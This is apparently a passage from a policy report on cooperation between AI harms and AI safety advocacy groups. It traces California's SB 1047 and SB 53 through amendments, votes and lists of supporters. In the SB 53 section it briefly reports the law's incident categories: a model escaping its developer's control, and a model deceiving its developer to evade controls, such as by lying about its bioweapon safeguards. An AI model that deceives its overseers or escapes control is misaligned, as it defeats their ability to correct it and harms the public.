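In a conference paper, Müller-Perron (2025) and a co-author applied the framework to American AI policy under President Biden. They coded the beliefs, resources and strategies of two coalitions, the "innovation regulationists," who favored minimal regulation, and the "ethical regulationists," who wanted stricter controls. They credited the first coalition with keeping binding rules limited. They therefore found one pro-regulation coalition, but a label that covers everyone in favor of stricter controls could include the ACLU and FLI even if they had never spoken to each other.

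*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, found more divisions. Lake searched 326 position papers from the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI for wording that signaled a policy belief, and found it in about 9% of sentences. An algorithm then sorted the papers into six clusters by emphasis. One cluster stressed fundamental rights, and nongovernmental organizations wrote about 44% of its papers. The largest took regulation for granted and focused on standards, certification and oversight. The other four stressed innovation, compliance costs, medical safety or a mixture of themes.

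At least two clusters in Lake's results favored regulation, but neither matches the American safety camp. This may be partly because the list of beliefs had no separate category for catastrophic risk, and partly because the consultation took place in 2020. Lake says explicitly that the clusters show similar beliefs, not coordinated lobbying.

The thesis is more useful on what happens to beliefs when officials write a law. Lake compared each cluster with the Commission's 2020 policy paper and then with the AI Act of 2024. From the first text to the second, similarity fell least for the cluster that stressed oversight and standards and most for the clusters that stressed innovation and compliance costs. Demands about rights survived mainly as prohibitions or requirements for human oversight. A statute has to contain more procedure than a policy paper, so these differences are weak evidence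 of who had influence. But they do give allies with different values a reason to ask for procedures, which are the easiest demands to write into law.

A third answer is that there were no settled coalitions to count. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 American state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and followed AI legislation in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. About 2% of the legislators they contacted replied. Among respondents, 73% considered the social and ethical risks of AI a major concern, with little difference between the parties. The parties differed more over remedies, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans supporting formal government regulation.

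The legislative debates show how cooperation can break down. A 2019 Idaho bill on software that assesses defendants before trial would originally have required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem. The Republican sponsor, Representative Greg Chaney, began to stress transparency, legislators removed the bias requirement, and the bill passed unanimously. In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 bill that required employers to tell applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews. Two years later, an amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race lost the support of a number of Republicans. In Colorado, 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified in favor of a bill on discrimination by insurers, which passed on a party-line vote.

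Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI issues become partisan when people link them to subjects the parties already disagree on, such as racial justice. A safety group that needs Republican votes therefore has a reason to keep discrimination out of a bill, even though discrimination may be the main reason a civil rights ally would support it. The Idaho sponsor made a similar trade and won every vote by removing the part about bias. However, all the bills in the study passed, so it can't show how often such trades fail, and none of the bills concerned frontier models.

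Stewart, Mullins and Greitens (2025), in *Narratives in the nascent policy subsystem of AI biometrics*, also found little sign of organized coalitions. They read 130 public comments that the White House received in 2021 and 2022 on technologies such as facial recognition. Nonprofit interest groups sent 44 of them. Only one comment was joint, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Digital Democracy and the Consumer Federation of America, which all work on digital or consumer rights. Strong coordination was therefore uncommon even among groups with similar concerns.

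Researchers find one pro-regulation coalition when they sort groups by whether they want stricter rules, but several when they sort them by their reasons. None of the four studies separates harms-focused from safety-focused groups and then checks which of them worked together.

### Cooperation without shared beliefs

A common opponent can bring groups together even if they agree on little else. *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation* (Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 works on how coalitions coordinate, gives several examples. After an oil spill off Santa Barbara, California, coastal residents and environmental groups that had seldom dealt with each other began to fight offshore drilling together. Dutch fishermen joined environmentalists against a coastal protection plan that threatened fish stocks.

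AI harms groups and AI safety groups plausibly share an opponent in the companies and politicians who resist regulation. In *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, the AI Now Institute complains of a "swift and aggressive narrative attack on AI regulation", and many safety groups would agree with that description. The groups could ally against this opponent without agreeing on which AI risks matter most, but they would have little reason to stay allied once the threat was gone.

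Groups that oppose the same policy don't always coordinate, though. In Sweden, many organizations opposed the expansion of fracking, but researchers found only scattered clusters of groups working together and no single coalition.

Groups may also cooperate because they give up almost nothing by supporting a particular clause. A safety-focused group loses little by supporting a rule that employers must tell applicants about AI, and a civil rights group loses little by supporting a rule that frontier developers must publish their safety policies. In the state debates, Jacobson and colleagues found that notice and consent requirements acted as a "lowest common denominator" between the parties. But Illinois Representative Mary Flowers warned that notifying applicants might do nothing about racial discrimination while making it easier for employers to justify using AI. If a group accepts a weak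 clause, legislators may also consider the matter closed.

Finally, allies may agree on a word without agreeing on what it means, which people in AI safety sometimes call a conflationary alliance. "Safety", "audit" and "accountability" are good candidates. Allies who accept a clause because they don't mind it know what they are supporting, but allies who agree on an ambiguous word may discover their disagreement only when somebody has to define it. Similarly, Jacobson and colleagues suggest that the parties' early support for light rules may be a "pseudo-consensus" that won't last once proposals become more detailed.

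Some safety advocates also object to vague alliances because they believe that only drastic measures, such as an international pause, would be enough, and that politicians won't adopt them without understanding why superhuman AI would be hard to control. A coalition that encourages lawmakers to think of AI as a collection of familiar problems could then win many votes but make that understanding less likely. This objection is stronger for people who want a pause than for a group that would be satisfied with incident reports and audits.

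### Five predictions

These explanations overlap, and more than one can be true of the same alliance. They do lead to different expectations about who joins a campaign and when they leave:

1. Campaigns to block a bill will attract more groups from both camps than campaigns to pass one. Opponents can have incompatible reasons, but people who write a bill must agree on a text. A fair test would compare sign-on letters with other sign-on letters, since sponsoring a bill takes far more work than signing against one. If letters in favor of AI bills draw equally broad support, the prediction is wrong.

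2. The two camps will agree on procedures more often than on purposes. They should be able to support disclosure, whistleblower protection and outside audits together, and have more trouble with bans or with any clause that ranks one kind of harm above another. Regular joint support for a pause on frontier training, or for strict discrimination rules, would count against this.

3. Joint support will shrink as lawmakers define their terms. If an alliance depends on an ambiguous word, groups should start to leave when a bill says what auditors must look for and whose complaints count. If it depends on shared policy core beliefs, they should stay and bargain over the details.

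4. Strong coordination between the camps will be rare and will depend on a few trusted go-betweens. Research that Wesche and colleagues review suggests that a trusted broker can connect people who wouldn't have chosen each other for their beliefs. Bridging organizations should therefore appear more often in jointly sponsored bills than in sign-on letters, which a group can join without knowing the other signers. The prediction fails if groups from the two camps regularly draft bills together without any such intermediary.

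5. An alliance against a common opponent will split when that opponent offers one camp something it wants. Suppose Congress offered federal rules for frontier models in exchange for preemption of state laws on discrimination. If policy core beliefs decide the matter, safety-focused groups should be more willing to accept than harms-focused groups. A split that ran through the middle of each camp would point to something else, such as different views of whether Congress would keep its side of the bargain.

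## How California's SB 1047 divided civil society

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill dealt mainly with how companies develop the largest AI models, while most other state AI measures dealt with what systems produce, such as discriminatory decisions or false information. It had prominent supporters and opponents in industry, government and civil society (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Harms-focused groups had to decide whether to back a bill that did little about the harms they worked on.

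SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (Encode's name at the time) and Economic Security California Action. The last sponsored the bill out of concern about market concentration, but its witness at a June hearing, Ari Kagan, didn't mention the subject. According to the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), Kagan warned that the next generation of models might be able to knock out California's electric grid or cause a pandemic. He also argued that voluntary promises cause responsible companies to fall behind their competitors.

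A group that doesn't trust the largest technology companies to set fair prices has little reason to trust them to judge their own safety tests. Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) calls for the "Accountability of Big Tech" in its headline and gives the safety rules and the public computing cluster equal prominence in its subheading.

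### What the bill required

Wiener and the legislative committees rewrote the bill several times. By June, when staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published *SB 1047* (2024), the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. No known model was that large, and Encode Justice assured legislators that the bill would not burden smaller startups. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), writing for a coalition of trade associations, replied that size is a poor guide to danger because a small malicious model can do more damage than a large, well-run one. In *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and its allies doubted that anyone could work out the "average market price" of computing, on which the $100 million test depended.

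The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". One was mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The others were mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, caused either by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms to public safety counted if they were about as severe. The list didn't include discrimination, however widespread. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, called the exercise "speculative fiction". FLI supported the bill but wanted to remove the $500 million threshold, which it thought developers couldn't assess in early testing.

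Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol that specified tests for dangerous abilities and the conditions for a shutdown. Senior staff had to make sure the company followed the protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and add reasonable safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

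The spring version of the bill required developers to decide, before training a model, whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities. CalChamber called this a catch-22. Staff for the Senate Judiciary Committee answered that developers who couldn't rule them out could still train the model with protections in place. The Assembly committee ended the dispute in June by removing the exemption for models that developers declared harmless, so every developer of a covered model had to follow a protocol. Supporters noted that large developers had already promised similar testing at the White House and at a summit in Seoul.

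Developers also had to be able to shut a model down. CalChamber said this would make it hard to publish models for others to use, so the committee limited the duty to copies the developer controlled.

If a developer broke the rules, California's attorney general could sue. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For any covered model, those maximums came to at least $10 million and $30 million. A court could also order the developer to delete the model, but only after some harm or an imminent threat to public safety. CalChamber wanted the person who misused a model to be liable, arguing that developers can't foresee every use. Encode Justice's founder, Sneha Revanur, thought the liability provision clarified the duty of care that developers already had under ordinary injury law.

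The bill's requirements for independent audits became stricter over time. The early text suggested audits "as appropriate", and FLI objected that "Big Tech companies should not be grading their own homework." The Assembly committee made audits compulsory from 2028, with auditors accredited by the state. The version that Newsom vetoed required them every year, according to Covington & Burling's *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill* (2024). Audits also appealed to some groups outside the safety camp. In its *Statement on Gov. Newsom's Veto of California's Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024), Accountable Tech, which campaigns against abuses by large technology companies, singled out audits and testing as the safeguards that California had lost.

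SB 1047 would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to record the identity, means of payment, business purpose and IP addresses of any customer who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. The companies would have had to keep these records for seven years and give them to the state on request. Wiener thought a cloud company should at least know who was buying that much computing power. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, objected on privacy grounds.

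A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would review developers' reports, accredit auditors and, from 2027, adjust the computing threshold. CalChamber particularly disliked the power to adjust the threshold. The Assembly committee also had reservations about an office that could decide both whom the law covered and how strictly to apply it, and placed the office under a five-member board with seats for industry, academia and open-source developers.

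Hardly anyone opposed CalCompute, the public computing cluster that researchers, startups and community groups would have shared. EFF praised the idea but, like FLI, worried about who would pay for it. EFF wanted the state to fund the cluster fully so that the companies it was meant to compete with couldn't influence it. Although EFF and FLI disagreed about most of the bill, both were suspicious of large technology companies.

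### EFF's conditional support

In a three-page letter to the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 26, EFF's *S.B. 1047* (2024), EFF officially took the position "support if amended". But its proposed amendment would have reduced the bill to CalCompute, so EFF did not support the provisions that the safety groups cared most about.

Hayley Tsukayama, who signed the letter, first objected to the bill's vague language. The bill counted a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" by a model as a safety incident, but defined neither "sustained sequence" nor "unsafe behavior". It also covered unlisted threats "of comparable severity" to the listed ones without saying who would compare them or how. Tsukayama feared that very few people would understand how to comply and that only the richest corporations could afford to operate. Economic Security California Action shared her worry about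 concentrated power but supported the bill.

EFF also objected to the bill's criminal penalties. Developers had to certify their safety determinations under penalty of perjury, which EFF thought would punish people for failing to predict the future. That was a little overstated, since perjury normally involves a knowing falsehood, and the bill protected developers who made a mistake in good faith and reported it within 30 days of finishing training. Tsukayama answered, surely correctly, that some problems take longer than that to appear.

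She also doubted that a developer can make a model safe by itself. Her example, phishing emails, came from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A phishing email is an ordinary email that asks the reader to click on a link, and the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. The only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is therefore to stop it from writing emails. The example works well for fraud but is less convincing for the harms the bill listed, since detailed help with a biological weapon can be dangerous in itself.

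EFF objected to the customer checks because they involved seven years of personal records and unclear limits on who could demand them. It also worried that officials might order the shutdown of models people were using lawfully. It said that concentrating on long-term catastrophe "pulls attention away from AI-enabled harms that are directly before us", but gave this familiar distraction argument only one sentence. Most of the letter was about drafting and civil liberties, which legislators can address.

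Legislators acted on some of EFF's requests. By June the phrase about unsafe behavior was gone, and in August Wiener dropped the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division. The bill kept its catch-all for comparable harms and its duties for computing providers. At the June hearing, EFF's representative, Danielle Kando-Kaiser, repeated that the group would support the bill if amended, which is its last known position. She spoke in the middle of a line of opponents, and the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said this had confused her. It is unclear whether the August changes altered EFF's view, but they fell well short of what it had asked for.

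### The open-source objection

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and modify it. The developers can't recall downloaded copies. An early Senate Judiciary Committee summary of SB 1047 described a "kill switch" that reached all copies and derivatives of a model, which developers could not have provided for published weights. The June amendment solved that problem by exempting copies outside the developer's control.

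Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, was harder to deal with. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for a modified copy unless someone else had fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing that brought a model under the bill. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across so wide a range of fine-tuning. OpenAI had said that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of text), were enough to start changing a model's behavior. Leaked figures, which may be unreliable, put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens. Someone could therefore change a model with a tiny fraction of the data used to train it, and the original developer might be responsible for the result.

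In the August version, responsibility passed to anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. Many harmful changes would cost far less, and the original developer would still have been responsible for those, although it now had to show only "reasonable care". A cautious company might still have decided it was safest to keep its weights private. Redrafting would not have settled whether that was a flaw in the bill. Open-source developers saw it as a serious drawback, but a safety group could see it as the law working as intended, at least for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

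Businesses and academics argued against the bill more forcefully than harms groups did. Local News Matters reported that more than 130 startup founders and the investment firm Y Combinator warned that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech". CalChamber (2024) publicized a letter against it from AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also opposed it. A few months earlier, the Senate committee had cited her complaint that public researchers lacked computing power in arguing for CalCompute.

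### The House Democrats and Encode's reply

In August several of California's Democrats in Congress publicly opposed the bill, which members of Congress rarely do with state legislation. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote against it early in the month. Lofgren, Ro Khanna and other representatives then wrote to Newsom urging a veto, and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" in a statement.

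Sunny Gandhi replied to the representatives on Encode Justice's behalf in *Setting the Record Straight*. They thought that the science of testing was too immature, that the bill would hurt open-source developers and that companies might leave California. Gandhi answered that waiting for perfect knowledge of a risk does not reduce it, and that leaving wouldn't exempt companies, because the bill applied to any company doing business in the state. The representatives had also complained that developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that didn't exist. Gandhi called this false. It was false by August, when the bill only required developers to consider such guidance, some of which had come out in July. The spring version did require developers to implement it, so the representatives may have been criticizing an old draft.

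The representatives also wanted lawmakers to deal with immediate problems such as deepfakes and misinformation. Gandhi conceded that SB 1047 didn't address them but called the choice a false one, and described Encode's approach as "both/and". Encode, a sponsor of the bill, was already working on pornographic deepfakes and violations of civil liberties. Since 2023, the distraction argument had spread to members of Congress who favored lighter rules for frontier developers.

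Gandhi also told the representatives that if they disliked state rules, they should write a federal law, since preemption "exists precisely for this purpose". Congress was deadlocked in 2024, so the suggestion carried little risk.

### Amendments, votes and the veto

On August 15 the Assembly Appropriations Committee released the bill from its suspense file with major amendments. These dropped the new state office and the penalty for perjury, replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", and added protections for open-source models. Maria Bustamante, who summarized the amendments for the European Audiovisual Observatory, attributes them to industry advice. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* notes that many of them followed suggestions from Anthropic. The company didn't get all it wanted, but it told Newsom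 on August 21 that compliance was probably feasible. Google, Meta and OpenAI remained opposed.

Consumer Watchdog, a California consumer group, initially described SB 1047 favorably, comparing it to the safety rules that nobody imposed on Facebook 20 years before. After a compromise with developers changed the bill, the group's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* said the new version had "a little less teeth". The article also reported that lawmakers had weakened AB 2930, a bill on discriminatory algorithms.

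Opposition in the legislature grew even as the bill got milder, according to the records kept by LegiScan's *CA SB1047* and FastDemocracy.

| Vote | Date in 2024 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | May 21 | 32 | 1 |
| Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | June 18 | 8 | 0 |
| Assembly Judiciary Committee | July 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Assembly Appropriations Committee | August 15 | 11 | 3 |
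| Full Assembly | August 28 | 48 | 16 |
| Senate, on the Assembly's changes | August 29 | 30 | 9 |

The bill received six fewer Assembly votes than the 54 needed to override a veto. Both sides therefore spent September lobbying Newsom, and the bill's supporters brought in organizations that had little previous involvement with frontier AI. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* published letters from SAG-AFTRA, which represents 160,000 performers; the National Organization for Women (NOW); and Fund Her, a political committee that helps elect progressive women.

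SAG-AFTRA, NOW and Fund Her all accepted the safety camp's warnings and connected them to a grievance of their own. SAG-AFTRA cited its members' experience of deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses. SB 1047 would have done nothing about either, but the union called it "a measured first step". NOW relied on experts' warnings of catastrophe and added that a catastrophe would disproportionately harm women and other vulnerable groups. Its president, Christian Nunes, told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold Big Tech accountable. Fund Her feared that regulation would come too late, as it had for children with social media.

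Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system, as Dark Reading's *Calif. Gov. Vetoes AI Safety Bill Aimed at Big Tech Players* reported. A harms-focused group would use roughly the same criteria to decide what to regulate, since Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination also singles out high-risk systems. CalChamber had likewise complained that the bill regulated the technology and not its "high-risk applications". But the objection is a weak answer to the bill's supporters, who wanted rules for large models because they feared what such models might be able to do. A model can have a dangerous ability before anyone uses it for anything sensitive.

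The governor had approved 17 other AI laws in 30 days, mainly on deepfakes and digital likenesses, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. SAG-AFTRA lost on SB 1047 but saw California act on the issues that mattered most to its members, while the safety groups got no comparable laws.

### Where the split ran

The committee lists include no advocacy group from the harms side among the bill's outright opponents. In June the bill had 39 registered supporters, many of them AI safety organizations and small technology companies. Others included the California council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), the Latino Community Foundation and Indivisible, a progressive network. All 19 opponents were business groups, as were the two organizations that opposed the bill unless amended. EFF and Oakland Privacy, a local group that works on surveillance, were the only two groups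 listed as "support if amended".

The ACLU, EPIC, the AI Now Institute and DAIR are on neither the April nor the June list. The sponsors' *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) doesn't name them as supporters either, although its list ends with "and more". Their absence doesn't show what they thought of the bill, because AB 2930 was a more obvious use of a civil rights group's time and the committee lists have gaps. EFF wrote to the Senate committee a week before the April analysis came out but isn't listed in it. FLI's Landon Klein spoke in favor of the bill at the June hearing, but FLI isn't on the June list.

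SB 1047 divided AI harms groups from each other more than it divided them from AI safety groups. Some harms groups supported the bill, some privacy groups wanted to remove most of it, and some prominent organizations took no recorded position. There was little sign of a split among safety groups. FLI's criticisms were requests for a stronger bill, and Redwood Research and FAR AI, which do technical safety research, registered their support.

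The supporters on the harms side were mostly unions and membership organizations, and the only two groups there with formal reservations were digital rights groups. This is plausibly because a union can endorse a bill's purpose without caring much how it defines a computing cluster, while a privacy lawyer has to consider the definitions too. Support also took little effort. Most of the supporters outside the safety camp signed a letter or registered a position, and only Economic Security California Action did the work of a sponsor.

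Support for SB 1047 grew as its text became more specific, which suggests that vague language was not what held the coalition together. SEIU and the Latino Community Foundation joined between April and June, and NOW and SAG-AFTRA publicly backed the bill once the text was final. Dislike of large technology companies better explains their support. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund made joining easier by telling KQED that people could support the bill without finding extinction plausible, since hackers might use AI to take down critical infrastructure.

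Even the attacks on the safety camp's motives now came from investors. Fortune (2024) quoted Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, dismissing a list of the bill's supporters as "EA just doing EA things", a reference to effective altruism, the movement behind much of the safety camp's funding. Critics on the harms side had made that complaint in 2023 because they thought the safety camp was too close to the industry, while Tan made it on behalf of investors who wanted the industry left alone.

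## Why transparency laws drew support from both camps

On September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, another bill on frontier models by Senator Wiener. SB 53 is a transparency mandate that requires large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, but doesn't define an unacceptable level of risk. That helped it win support from Newsom, from one of the companies it covers, and from a number of unions and child-safety groups. The best-known civil rights and digital rights organizations are not among its registered supporters.

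### What developers must disclose

Most of SB 53's duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company would consider a model dangerous, what it does when a model might cross one, and how it protects model weights from theft. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

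When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators in them. Companies that pass the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold only have to publish basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses. Any developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety, as long as it explains the redactions and keeps the full text for five years.

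"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision
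- escaped the control of its developer or user

Some information goes to the state in confidence. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office doesn't have to review those reports. From 2027, the office will issue a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies.

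Most incidents on the law's list involve actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, calls this requirement a world first and gives the example of a model that lies about how well its safeguards prevent it from helping to build a bioweapon.

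Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. If a large developer lies, fails to report or breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026). That is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company in the top tier. Whether a company is penalized also depends on what it chose to promise, since a vague framework is easier to obey than a specific one.

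### Why disclosure requires less agreement

People who support a safety standard have to agree on what counts as safe. To back SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, a group had to believe that critical harm was likely enough to justify the ban and that somebody could judge the risk. A group can be unsure about both and still think that companies should disclose their test results.

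SB 53's sponsors, Secure AI Project and its allies, stressed to legislators that the bill set no technical standards, in a letter quoted by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, said in a press release from Encode AI (2025) that "reasonable people can disagree about many aspects of AI policy" but that reporting requirements were clearly sensible.

The two camps can also use the same documents for different purposes. A safety researcher can check whether a company has quietly raised the threshold at which it calls a model dangerous. A group that campaigns against technology companies can show what a company knew and when. The experts whom Newsom convened after the SB 1047 veto had something like this use in mind when they recalled how tobacco companies hid what they knew about lung cancer. Both uses depend on publication. California's law makes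 companies publish their safety plans, though in less detail than the plans they give privately to a government agency under the EU's AI Act.

SB 53 also gave some supporters a reason to back it that had little to do with disclosure, because it revived CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047. The bill set up a 14-member consortium to plan the cluster, with three seats for unions and three for ethicists, consumer advocates and other public interest groups. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, which sponsored the bill with Encode and Secure AI Project, called the cluster "a public option for cloud computing".

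On September 24, Encode, Design It For Us (a youth group) and 21 other organizations urged Newsom to sign the bill, in a letter published by Encode AI (2025). Most of the signers work on children's safety, youth or social media. They argued that legislators had failed to foresee what social media would do to a generation of young people, that disclosure rules would have given policymakers an earlier warning, and that the same companies were now building advanced AI.

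The comparison explains why a parents' group would care about frontier models, but it overstates what SB 53 covers. The signers noted that millions of young people already use advanced AI through social media and other services. But if a chatbot encouraged one teenager to self-harm, that would almost certainly not count as a critical safety incident, so the developer wouldn't have to report it. SB 53 was valuable to these groups mostly as a precedent.

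The signers could also reuse an existing legal case instead of working out a shared one. Four paragraphs of their letter, on how the bill follows the expert report, repeat the earlier letter from Secure AI Project and its allies almost word for word. One of those paragraphs still describes developers reporting incidents to the attorney general, although legislators had since given that role to the Office of Emergency Services. Child-safety groups could therefore join with little effort, by signing a safety group's analysis with a new introduction about social media.

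### From a narrow bill to a signed law

SB 53 began as a bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute, as a spring analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee shows. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0 in May.

Newsom's experts published their final report on June 17. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group endorsed no particular bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with more disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation. Wiener added disclosure and incident reporting to SB 53 in early July. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked a basis in evidence, so it helped that SB 53 followed his own experts' advice.

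The bill was at its strongest in mid-July, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) published its first analysis. Wiener agreed to the committee's request for yearly independent audits from 2030, which would give auditors time to prepare, and for a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare startups. On September 5, he narrowed the bill to answer its opponents:

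- The audits disappeared.
- The revenue threshold rose to $500 million. Developers below it kept only the basic report and the duty to report incidents, plus the ban on false statements and the whistleblower rules.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of risks from internal use. They now send the state confidential summaries.
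- The theft of a model's weights became a reportable incident only if it led to death or injury. In July the theft alone had been enough.
- The attorney general lost the power to update the definition of a large developer. Another department now recommends changes to the legislature.

Developers also no longer had to describe their safety procedures "in specific detail". CalChamber and its allies had compared such disclosure to a bank posting a plan of its security cameras online. One change, however, widened the definition of catastrophic risk by lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or injuries to more than 50.

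Most of these cuts hurt the safety groups more than their allies. A model could be dangerous even while only its developer was using it, and someone who stole its weights could remove its safeguards long before anyone was hurt. Child-safety groups lost less, because even the July bill had offered them little information about child safety.

The table compares the signed law with the bill that Newsom vetoed.

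| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Test models, add safeguards and withhold any that pose an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and risk summaries |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits | Disclosure of how the company uses outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Liability | Up to 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation, with no new liability for harm |
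| Registered supporters | 39 in June 2024, many of them AI safety groups and small technology companies | 54 in September 2025, including Anthropic, several unions and about a dozen child-safety and youth groups |

In 2024, Anthropic told Wiener that it couldn't support SB 1047 without amendments, KQED reported. It later endorsed SB 53 because the bill relied on disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Anthropic also said the bill would formalize what it and other leading developers already did. A law that requires what companies already do may not change much, but Anthropic argued that without it, competition might tempt them to disclose less.

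The trade associations got many of the changes they wanted but still opposed the bill unless amended. They asked for 60 days to correct violations before any fine, and repeated their objection to SB 1047, that size is a poor guide to danger. They had a point, since Newsom's experts had also warned against thresholds based on company size. Legislators conceded in the bill's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that smaller developers might one day pose a catastrophic risk and that the state might then need another law.

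SB 53, the disclosure bill, received slightly fewer votes in favor in the legislature than SB 1047 had. The Assembly passed it by 45 to 7, with three fewer votes in favor than the earlier bill, though opposition there fell by more than half. The Senate accepted the final text by 29 to 8, with one fewer vote in favor, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The bigger change came from the governor, who had vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53.

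### Who joined and who stayed away

Support grew as the bill got weaker. The Assembly committee listed 40 supporters in July and 56 in September, counting Encode three times under different names. None of the July supporters left. Staff cautioned that some advocates might not have had time to react to the latest amendments, but 18 of the supporters signed the letter to Newsom nearly three weeks after the cuts, so at least those 18 knew what the weaker bill contained.

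The coalition behind SB 53 was largely new. In June 2024, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed 39 organizations as supporting SB 1047. Only about ten of them registered support for SB 53, including SEIU California, Indivisible and Redwood Research. The SB 53 lists do not include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, or SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women, which had urged Newsom to sign it.

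The newcomers on the harms side included TechEquity Action, which works on technology's effects on workers and housing, and the Center for Digital Democracy, a consumer privacy group. The California Federation of Labor Unions, Common Sense Media and several parents' organizations also joined. Oakland Privacy had offered to support SB 1047 only if legislators amended it, but it backed SB 53 from the spring. One plausible reason is that SB 53 doesn't require cloud companies to collect and keep records about their customers.

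The Electronic Frontier Foundation took the same position as Oakland Privacy on SB 1047, but it isn't listed as a supporter or opponent of SB 53. Neither are the ACLU, EPIC, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Leadership Conference, AI Now, DAIR or Data & Society. The listed opponents were all business groups. Several of the absent organizations work mainly at the national level, and SB 53 doesn't cover policing, credit or housing.

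"Both camps" therefore overstates the breadth of SB 53's support. The safety groups found allies among organizations that already had grievances against technology companies, usually over social media or work. They had much less success with organizations that specialize in issues of discrimination and surveillance.

### New York's RAISE Act

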